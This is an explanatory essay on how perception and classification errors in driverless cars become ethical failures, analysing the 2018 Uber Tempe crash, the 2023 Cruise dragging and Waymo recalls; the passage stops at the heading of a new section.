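# How perception and classification errors turn into ethical failures in autonomous systems

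## How does a machine decide what is in front of it, and when is its mistake an ethical failure?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Driverless cars are the most familiar kind, but some drones, weapons and factory robots are also autonomous. The machine's software uses sensor readings to continually estimate what is nearby, what kind of thing each object is and where it is heading. These estimates are usually good, but a bad one can make a car brake hard for a drifting plastic bag or drive into a person. Whether hitting the person is a technical fault or a moral wrong depends a good deal on how the estimate led to the action.

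### From sensor reading to action

A driverless car might approach a man pushing a loaded handcart across a street at dusk. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design for driving such a car as a chain of separate modules, each working on the output of the one before.

The software first detects that something is there, then determines what it is. Many cars use three kinds of sensor for detection. Lidar times the return of laser pulses, radar does the same with radio waves, and cameras supply images. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, credits lidar with precise geometry, cameras with reading signs and colours, and radar with measuring speed and working through rain or fog. At this stage, the man and his cart appear in the sensor data as a cluster of points.

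The software tracks that cluster by linking it to clusters in earlier readings. It estimates motion from the stored past positions, called the tracking history. For example, two positions 14 centimetres apart, recorded a tenth of a second apart, give 1.4 metres per second, a walking pace. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a 2026 comparison of driving designs, treats tracking as essential because forecasting where something will go depends on knowing where it has been.

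Classification then gives the thing a label, chosen from a list of categories that designers write in advance. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives four categories for the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". None of the four is specific to a man with a handcart. The system might label him a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and the label might change from one reading to the next, which engineers call label flicker.

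Path prediction forecasts where he will be over the next several seconds, typically from his label and tracking history. Finally, the planner chooses what the car will do, and a control layer converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second. At ten cycles a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) moves two metres between estimates.

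Some newer cars no longer use separate components for these steps. Tesla's driving software became a single neural network in 2024, running from camera images to vehicle controls. Waymo has merged many small modules into fewer large models, but not into a single network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that its system still produces explicit objects and attributes. A separate layer checks every path the main model generates. A single network can misread a handcart as easily as a modular system can, but investigators may find no label afterwards to show where the error occurred.

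### Errors, scores and calibration

Suppose a car detects 1,000 things, of which 100 are pedestrians. The numbers here are invented, and round on purpose.

| What the thing is | Labelled "pedestrian" | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 90 correct | 10 misses | 100 |
| Not a pedestrian | 30 false alarms | 870 correct | 900 |

A miss, or false negative, occurs when a classifier fails to recognise something that is there, and a false alarm, or false positive, occurs when it detects something that is not there. The classifier in the table is right 960 times in 1,000, but it misses one pedestrian in ten, and a quarter of its "pedestrian" labels are wrong.

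A high overall accuracy can hide frequent errors on a less common class. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested a classifier that was running in a self-driving fleet in Tokyo and found that its top label was right 96.8% of the time. In the driving data they released from that fleet, 82% of the objects were cars and 4% were pedestrians. With that mix, a classifier could mislabel half of all pedestrians and lose only about two percentage points of overall accuracy.

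*The missing link*, a 2021 paper on safety arguments for perception software, points out that failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while missing one far away may be harmless. It therefore defines error patterns by distance, such as all misses within 20 metres.

Classifiers attach a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, to each label, and designers pick a threshold below which the software discards the result. Raising the threshold in the example might cut the false alarms from 30 to 10 but increase the misses from 10 to 20. Lowering it would have the opposite effect. The threshold they choose may no longer be suitable when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 paper that reviews two studies of this problem, concludes that unfamiliar conditions make detectors less reliable mainly by causing more misses. Both studies had set their thresholds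 using familiar data, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions.

A score is only useful if it means what it appears to mean. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right: labels with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time, in the example that *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a 2026 survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, gives. To measure it, engineers sort detections into bins by score and compute

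calibration error = Σ w × |s − p|

where, for each bin, s is the average score, p is the share of detections that were correct, and w is the bin's share of all detections. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, found an average gap of about 16 percentage points for a lidar-based detector on ordinary city driving, and about 22 points on artificially corrupted sensor data. Refitting the scores separately for each category brought the gaps down to about 2 and 7. The type of detector matters too. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, a 2026 robustness study, found that lightweight detectors from the YOLO family stayed well calibrated in bad weather, while two larger kinds of detector did not.

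The formula averages only over detections, so a person the detector missed adds nothing to the error. A system can therefore have well-calibrated confidence scores for everything it reports and still fail to detect people.

A single score for one label also leaves out the alternatives. Class uncertainty is doubt about which category a thing belongs to, expressed as a probability for each category, such as 0.5 pedestrian, 0.3 bicycle and 0.2 "other" for the man with the handcart. Many classifiers produce this full list, but Ivanovic and colleagues note that forecasting software usually receives only the top entry. This discards useful information. In the Tokyo test, the right label was among the classifier's top three 99.2% of the time, so in three quarters of its errors the right label ranked second or third.

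The full list helps only if its probabilities are reliable, and the same researchers found that they were not in a large public dataset from Lyft. About 2.1% of the tracked objects changed top label while under observation, yet the probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. In one scene, the software labelled a pedestrian as a car while the person stood beside the vehicle, waiting to cross. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the label changes, so most of them were not momentary.

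### Doubt that more data would remove, and doubt that it would not

Some of the uncertainty about the man with the handcart is epistemic, meaning that more information could reduce it. The car could slow down and take another reading, or its makers could have trained the classifier on more handcarts. Some is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the world and would remain however good the sensors were. Whether the man will stop halfway across, for example, depends on a decision he has not made yet. The label itself may also have no right answer. Even with a perfect photograph, human annotators could disagree about whether a man leaning into a cart is a pedestrian or a slow vehicle. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on such cases, treats that ambiguity as a property of the task.

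Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition cannot be right as it stands. Suppose that in one place a fresh coin toss decides each label, while in another a single hidden coin, tossed once, decides them all. A model trained only on examples from the first place learns nothing about the hidden coin, however many it sees, but one example from the second place reveals how it landed. So "more data" has to mean more data of the right kind. A self-driving fleet that has never encountered a handcart will not learn about handcarts from another million miles on the same streets, but it might from a few recordings made in a market district.

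Young also identifies a problem with a common way of measuring uncertainty, which is to train several copies of a network and measure how much they disagree. Under some training conditions, the copies converge on the same answer even though the actual uncertainty has not decreased. Their agreement is then no evidence that the car's classification is reliable.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, a 2024 paper, argues that the two terms have too many meanings to be very useful, and proposes measuring uncertainty by the decision at stake. This seems more practical for driving. If the car would stop for either a pedestrian or a bicycle, it doesn't matter if it is unsure which one is ahead. But if it is unsure whether it has detected a man or a cloud of steam, it could drive on and kill him.

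### Three routes from a wrong label to harm

A wrong label can do harm only by changing a later step in the system. If the classifier calls a van a truck, the car will predict much the same movement for it and leave much the same gap.

The label given to an object can change how the software expects it to move. In an older build of Autoware, an open-source driving system, the *map_based_prediction* module predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow the shape of the road, and that people will move in a straight line except near crosswalks. Suppose the software labels a man crossing the road with a handcart as a car and predicts that he will travel along the next lane. At walking pace, he needs about two and a half seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. An approaching car covers 50 metres in that time, and the forecast gives it no reason to brake. The module has a partial safeguard: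 it predicts a straight path for a vehicle moving against the direction of its lane. The Uber test car's software assumed that an object in a traffic lane, when newly labelled a bicycle, would move with the traffic.

A system can also mispredict how an object will move without mislabelling it. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a possible error in predicting the pickup's motion and does not mention a labelling error.

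The second route is through the software's estimate of how much damage a collision would cause. A planner has to treat a paper bag differently from a concrete block, or it would swerve into traffic to avoid the bag. If the estimate is too low, the planner may accept a collision it should have avoided. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists a low "damage score" for a utility pole as one of several conditions for a defect, along with a gap in the map. The defect came to light after a low-speed crash in which nobody was hurt.

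Finally, the label can determine how the software responds. Autoware's *Road User Stop* module stops the car for people in or near its path. By default it reacts to pedestrians and bicycles and ignores motorcycles and "unknown" objects. Its documentation warns that the module may fail to stop if the classification is wrong. If the man with the handcart is labeled "unknown", this module will not stop for him, though other parts of the driving system might.

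False alarms cause harm in the same ways. Ivanovic and colleagues show a forecasting model that works well when a car is labeled "car". When the same car is labeled "pedestrian", the range of predicted movements widens sharply, which can suddenly change the driverless car's planned path. An unnecessary swerve or hard stop endangers passengers and anyone driving behind.

### When a mistake is an ethical failure

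A malfunction occurs when something stops working as its designers intended, such as when a lens cracks or a program crashes. Many harmful misreadings happen without a malfunction. For example, the Uber car in Tempe recorded no sensor or system failure on the trip that ended in a death.

Three conditions together make such an error an ethical failure. First, the risk must have been foreseeable. Anyone who builds a classifier knows that it will mislabel some people and can measure roughly how often, even though nobody could predict that this man would cross this street with a handcart. Second, a design choice must have made the classifier's uncertainty dangerous, such as passing on only the top label or ignoring unknown objects by default. These choices need not be careless, because a car that stopped for every unidentified object, however small, would hardly move and would risk being hit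 from behind.

The remaining condition is that someone bore a risk that nobody could justify to them. The man with the handcart did not order the ride, but the makers may be able to give him a reason he could accept: they tested the default, the remaining risk is tiny, and the alternatives would put him in more danger. They could not justify the risk to him by saying that they never got round to checking the setting. A good overall record counts for something, since he walks on the same streets that the technology may be making safer. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. But makers cannot use an average to excuse a hazard that they knew about and could easily have removed.

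This puts the moral weight on engineering decisions made months before any crash. Public debate has more often focused on trolley problems, thought experiments in which a vehicle must choose whom to kill. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that many other design choices matter far more morally. *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* also criticizes this focus and lists machine perception and classification among the subjects that deserve attention instead. The trolley problem assumes that the car knows who is in front of it, but this is often uncertain.

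A serious objection to calling any of this the machine's ethical failure is that a car does not understand what a person is and cannot weigh reasons or answer for what it did. On this view, only people and organisations can fail ethically. Talk of unethical machines may even help a company by shifting blame to its product. It also makes it harder to assign responsibility for crashes, a task that Basl and Behrends count among the field's main ethical challenges in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*.

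The objection that only people fail is right about blame, and it is compatible with the three conditions, since people are the ones who foresee risks, choose designs and owe others a justification. An ethical failure in an autonomous system is a human failure that harms someone through the machine. This is harder to apply to a single large network, where the response to unknown objects emerged from training and no engineer wrote a rule for it. We must then either find an earlier human choice or conclude that nobody did wrong. Usually there is such a choice, because somebody decided to put the system on the road without knowing how it would behave when it could not tell what was in front of it.

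## What went wrong in the 2018 Tempe crash?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. It was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg, 49, was walking from the median on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on.

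### From first detection to impact

The fullest account of the crash is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
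|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
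| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of its forecasts put her in the car's path. The car slowed slightly, but only for a right turn at the next intersection. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around what it had labelled an unknown object, but to the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible.

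Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

### How a steady walk became a series of new objects

Going by the lane widths in the report, Herzberg covered roughly 30 feet (9 metres) in those 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres per second. A straight line through her first few positions would have put her in the car's lane at about the time the car arrived, however the system classified her.

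The software could not project the pedestrian's path from her earlier positions because it ignored them whenever it reclassified her. It then treated her as a new object, and since a single position gives no speed or direction, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It reclassified her several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

Instead of using the object's history, the software predicted its path from how things with that label typically move. It assigned vehicles and bicycles a goal, such as following their lane. When either label lasted for more than one reading, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as static, and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It therefore would not brake for a person with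 that label who was about to step into the car's path.

Even if the software had correctly labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, it might still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian from one reading to the next. The analysis in the NTSB's final report makes clear that the system could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk and only failed to assign them a goal. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not label anyone a pedestrian there, and one sentence in the final report can give the same impression.

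*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for AI systems, attributes the failed forecast to the loss of path information at each change of label. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because the label stayed "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave the software a full second to record a path. Herzberg walked about a metre and a half sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted that she would travel up the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to its assumption about where bicycles go than to her recorded movement. Keeping the history through label changes would have helped only if the planner's forecast had given it enough weight.

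Uber had good reason to expect people to cross where Herzberg did. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained these operators on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies. Bruce Landsberg, the safety board's vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the report that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks. Yet Uber's software had no goal to represent a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, even though the company had prepared its operators for one.

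### The second without braking

The software forecast a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's rules for emergencies prevented it from braking.

Those rules set two limits on automatic braking. The car could decelerate at no more than 7 m/s², about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity. The rate at which deceleration increased, called jerk, could not exceed 5 m/s³. An emergency was any situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit.

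In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber said it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB found that the system alerted the operator only when suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, though IEEE Spectrum wrote that the alert came when suppression began.

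After the one-second delay, the software checked whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded the alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

These rules worked badly together. The car entered the emergency routine only when its permitted braking could not prevent a collision, and by the end of the one-second delay it was about 19 metres closer. Unless whatever was ahead had moved away or had never been there, the permitted braking would be even less adequate. The rules therefore allowed hard braking mostly in cases where the emergency had already resolved itself, and otherwise allowed only gentle braking.

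The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in experimental software that makes many mistakes. It objected to combining suppression with a rule against braking when the car could no longer avoid a crash.

The Volvo also had its own system, City Safety, which could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber's setup switched it off whenever the car was driving itself. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With City Safety on, the car avoided her in 17, mostly by slowing enough for her to get clear, and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car in the crash had also been going slightly faster than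 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was supposed to work. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a real car at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

### Could the car have stopped?

Adding up the recorded speeds gives an estimated distance to the point of impact of about 50 metres at 2.6 seconds before impact and about 22 metres at 1.2 seconds. These estimates may be slightly too long, since the same method gives 76 metres at 3.9 seconds, where the NTSB gives 243 feet (74 metres). The calculation below assumes a level, dry road, brakes that respond at once, and a steady speed when braking begins.

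A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a stops in a distance of

d = v² / 2a

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have stopped in 19.9² / 14, or about 28 metres.

The limit on how quickly braking can build up lengthens the stopping distance. At a jerk j of 5 m/s³, braking takes T = 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². During that time the car loses jT²/2 of its speed and covers a distance of vT − jT³/6. The Tempe car would have lost 4.9 m/s and covered 25.6 metres, then needed another 16 metres to stop from the remaining 15 m/s, for a total of about 42 metres.

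| Braking begins | Distance to point of impact | Stopping distance with immediate braking at 7 m/s² | Stopping distance with build-up at 5 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 seconds before impact | 50 m | 28 m | 42 m |
| 1.2 seconds before impact | 22 m | 27 m | 40 m |

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped about eight metres short of Herzberg without exceeding either of Uber's limits. The emergency rules would not have prevented this, since a stop within the limits did not count as an emergency. The car could still have stopped in time within those limits until about 2.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake because the software had just relabelled her a bicycle and forecast that she would stay out of the car's lane.

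At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could still have slowed down, though it could not have stopped within its braking limits. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39, with about a fifth of the energy. But the limit on how quickly braking could increase would have removed most of that benefit. Braking would still have been increasing at impact, and the car would have hit her at about 35 mph, or about 31 mph counting the slowing already under way for the turn.

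Tempe police calculated from tests at the site that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s². If it had begun braking at that rate 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of Herzberg. But that margin is smaller than the likely error in the estimate, and real brakes take a moment to reach full force. By the time suppression ended, the car was about three and a half metres from her, too close for any braking to make much difference.

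The wrong forecasts therefore did more damage than the braking rules. They lasted until it was too late for an ordinary hard stop to save her. The braking rules then prevented a slower collision, which she would have been more likely to survive.

### What Uber changed, and what its re-run showed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the design choices described above. The software now kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the suppression period, after testing shorter ones, and allowed the car to brake hard even if this would only make a crash less severe. It raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³.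 It moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's safety system could stay on, and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority.

The higher build-up limit and the end of suppression would have reduced the impact speed even with the same late forecast. If the maximum deceleration stayed at 7 m/s², a car that began braking under the new rules at 1.2 seconds would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph.

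Uber told investigators that removing suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But by then it was testing at 25 mph or less, and a slower car has more time to check what is ahead before it must brake hard. The result does not show that Uber could have removed suppression at 45 mph without more of this braking.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its revised software from September 2018. It reported that the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross in front of the car. According to the NTSB, Uber said the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and concluded that this would have prevented the crash.

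This is plausible, since the car needed only about 42 metres to stop even under the old limits. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had had six months to study. The new version also contained other changes, so the re-run cannot show which one made the difference. It also gives little evidence of how the new software handles label flicker, because this time the software got the label right early on. A stricter test would have forced the labels to keep changing and checked whether the car still braked.

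### Official causes and legal outcomes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety.

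The other contributing causes were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test with an operator on board. IEEE Spectrum reported that the governor's committee to oversee self-driving vehicles met only twice.

By law, the board's finding of a probable cause does not determine blame or liability. *What's my role?* recounts that prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised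 probation. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that in 2020 Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion.

### The operator or the design?

The evidence against Vasquez is substantial. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She knew that Uber banned phone use while driving. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the site could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react,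 and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

Two to four seconds is, if anything, a cautious estimate. It leaves about two seconds for braking, which is how long a full stop would take. But a braking car covers much less ground in that time than one travelling at constant speed, so an operator who braked somewhat later could still have stopped in time.

What Vasquez was looking at remains in dispute. Her lawyers said in court that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone on her knee, which showed a messaging program used by Uber employees. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports that she says Uber told her to monitor this channel continuously, while Uber says she was supposed to do so only when she was not driving. If her account is right, the company helped create the distraction. But she had earlier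 told investigators that she had been using the car's built-in tablet, and the tablet's records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. She pleaded guilty, so neither account was tested at trial.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green, a human-factors specialist, makes the most detailed case against naming Vasquez as the probable cause. Green notes that the safety board itself describes people as very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and that Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Inattention was therefore a predictable result of the job. In Green's view, investigators tend to treat the last person who could have prevented an accident as its cause, and everyone who acted earlier as only a contributor. Green also argues that the system should have warned Vasquez when it first had trouble identifying what was ahead.

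Green's argument about the label "probable cause" is persuasive, but it does not clear the operator entirely. Streaming a show is different from the drifting attention that anyone has on a dull drive, and the records suggest that hers was playing before the car reached a public road. Green also assigns much of the responsibility to Herzberg, who could have waited for the car to pass. Herzberg took a risk, and the NTSB thought that methamphetamine might have affected her judgement. But companies that test cars in cities have to expect some pedestrians to be drunk, confused or careless, and a car that can brake for them should do so.

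*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls Vasquez a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails. There is much truth in this. Uber relied on her to catch its software's mistakes, but the software gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before impact. That was too late to help an inattentive operator, though an attentive one might not have needed a warning. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars in the autumn of 2017, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage. In the eleven months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it knew the problem was not limited to one person.

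Uber's best defence is that everyone expects experimental software to make mistakes, which is why it put a trained person in the car. That plan would have been reasonable if the company had treated her attention as safety-critical and tested it as carefully as the brakes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* quotes the board's chair, who called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

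Vasquez is responsible for not watching the road, and the crash would probably not have happened if she had been. But the greater ethical failure was in the design and in how Uber ran its tests. The company could foresee that its software would mislabel people and that some of them would be crossing away from a crosswalk. It chose rules that turned those errors into wrong forecasts, and it had months to change them. Herzberg had no say in any of this. The difficulty of the alternatives would hardly justify the risk to her, since Uber adopted most of them within nine months of her death. Prosecuting Vasquez also did nothing to make the software safer, and the other 39 test cars at Uber's Tempe centre had the same version.

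## How have later robotaxis turned misreadings into harmful actions?

Uber's test car never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian, but the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023 had labelled her correctly for more than half a minute before the crash. In several later failures of driverless taxis, the software also detected what was in front of the car, often with the right label, but misjudged where it was, what it would do or how much it mattered.

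A robotaxi's harmful action can come from errors in perception, in priorities, or in both. In a perception error, the software misreads the scene or wrongly predicts where things will move. The planner can also put the wrong hazard first even when the software has read the scene well enough. Better sensors will not correct that mistake, and improving how the planner ranks hazards helps little if the car cannot tell that a lane is closed.

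### Cruise, October 2023: a person in the wrong place

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light at Market Street, as did a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. A woman was about to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety researcher Koopman (2024), combines the analysis's timelines into one.

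| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
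| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | The robotaxi moves off again |
| 8.8 | 0 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car's lidar had detected her 38 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her until the Nissan hit her. After that, it recognised her only intermittently. By the time she lay in the road, the software was braking for an object ahead that it was not tracking as a person.

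At the moment of impact, the woman was so close to the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The stored track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. This error led to the dragging. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but the software classed a side impact as less severe and responded by trying to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place.

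The car therefore moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. A side camera filmed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. It stopped the car only because her body was holding back one wheel, and it treated the difference in speed between that wheel and the others as a vehicle fault. Koopman notes that the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

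Label flicker did not cause the dragging. Cruise's collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not change how the car responded. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain labels, but Cruise did not apply the same caution to uncertain positions. The software acted on its best estimate of where the woman was, even though the estimate came from sensors that could barely detect her.

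It is less clear whether the car could have avoided the initial collision. Exponent calculated that, to do so, it had to begin braking 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable, while Koopman concludes that the car had enough time to avoid it. Both conclusions fit the calculation, but Koopman's holds only if the software needed no time to confirm what it was detecting. The car travelled more than four metres in the half a second before it braked, and Exponent accepts that earlier braking might have made the impact less severe.

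Koopman has a stronger case about the seconds before that. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken California's rule on slowing down for people in crosswalks. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the software was also predicting paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. It compared each path with the robotaxi's route but did not account for what would happen if the two collided.

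The dragging happened because the software had the wrong position and because Cruise's rules prioritized clearing the road over staying still after hitting someone. Koopman suggests that the company may have chosen those rules because its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Waiting for them would barely have delayed other drivers.

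According to Koopman, Cruise employees described tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical". Although the exact sequence was very unusual, anyone designing a response to collisions can foresee that a person hit by a car may end up under it, where the sensors have a poor view. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her, but would not have driven on without checking.

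Cruise says it updated its software to address the underlying problems, and it paused all driving nationwide. It recalled 950 vehicles in November. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits, partly because, the department said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company first briefed officials, the day after it happened. Cruise played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, but the connections often failed, and Cruise did not point out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive.

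### Waymo, December 2023: a pickup truck towed backwards

The two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix both approached it from behind. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the Waymos' lane on its right. The tow truck did not stop after the first contact, so the pickup was still blocking part of the road when the second car reached it. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

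Waymo traced the problem to the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle, which were turned sharply to one side. These were presumably the front wheels, which steer, because the pickup was travelling backwards. They kept it at a constant angle to the tow truck and off to one side, whereas a towed vehicle normally follows in line. If the software predicted that the pickup would swing back into line or travel in the direction it was pointing, the predicted path would have left the Waymo's lane. Waymo has not published the path the software predicted.

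The fault appears to lie in perception alone, specifically in the forecast of the truck's movement. The filing contains no evidence that the planner chose a collision to avoid something worse. The second crash also shows how errors repeat across a fleet. Two cars with the same software are much more likely than two human drivers to misjudge the same truck in the same way within minutes. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January, and filed the recall in February 2024.

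### Waymo, May 2024: a pole with a low damage score

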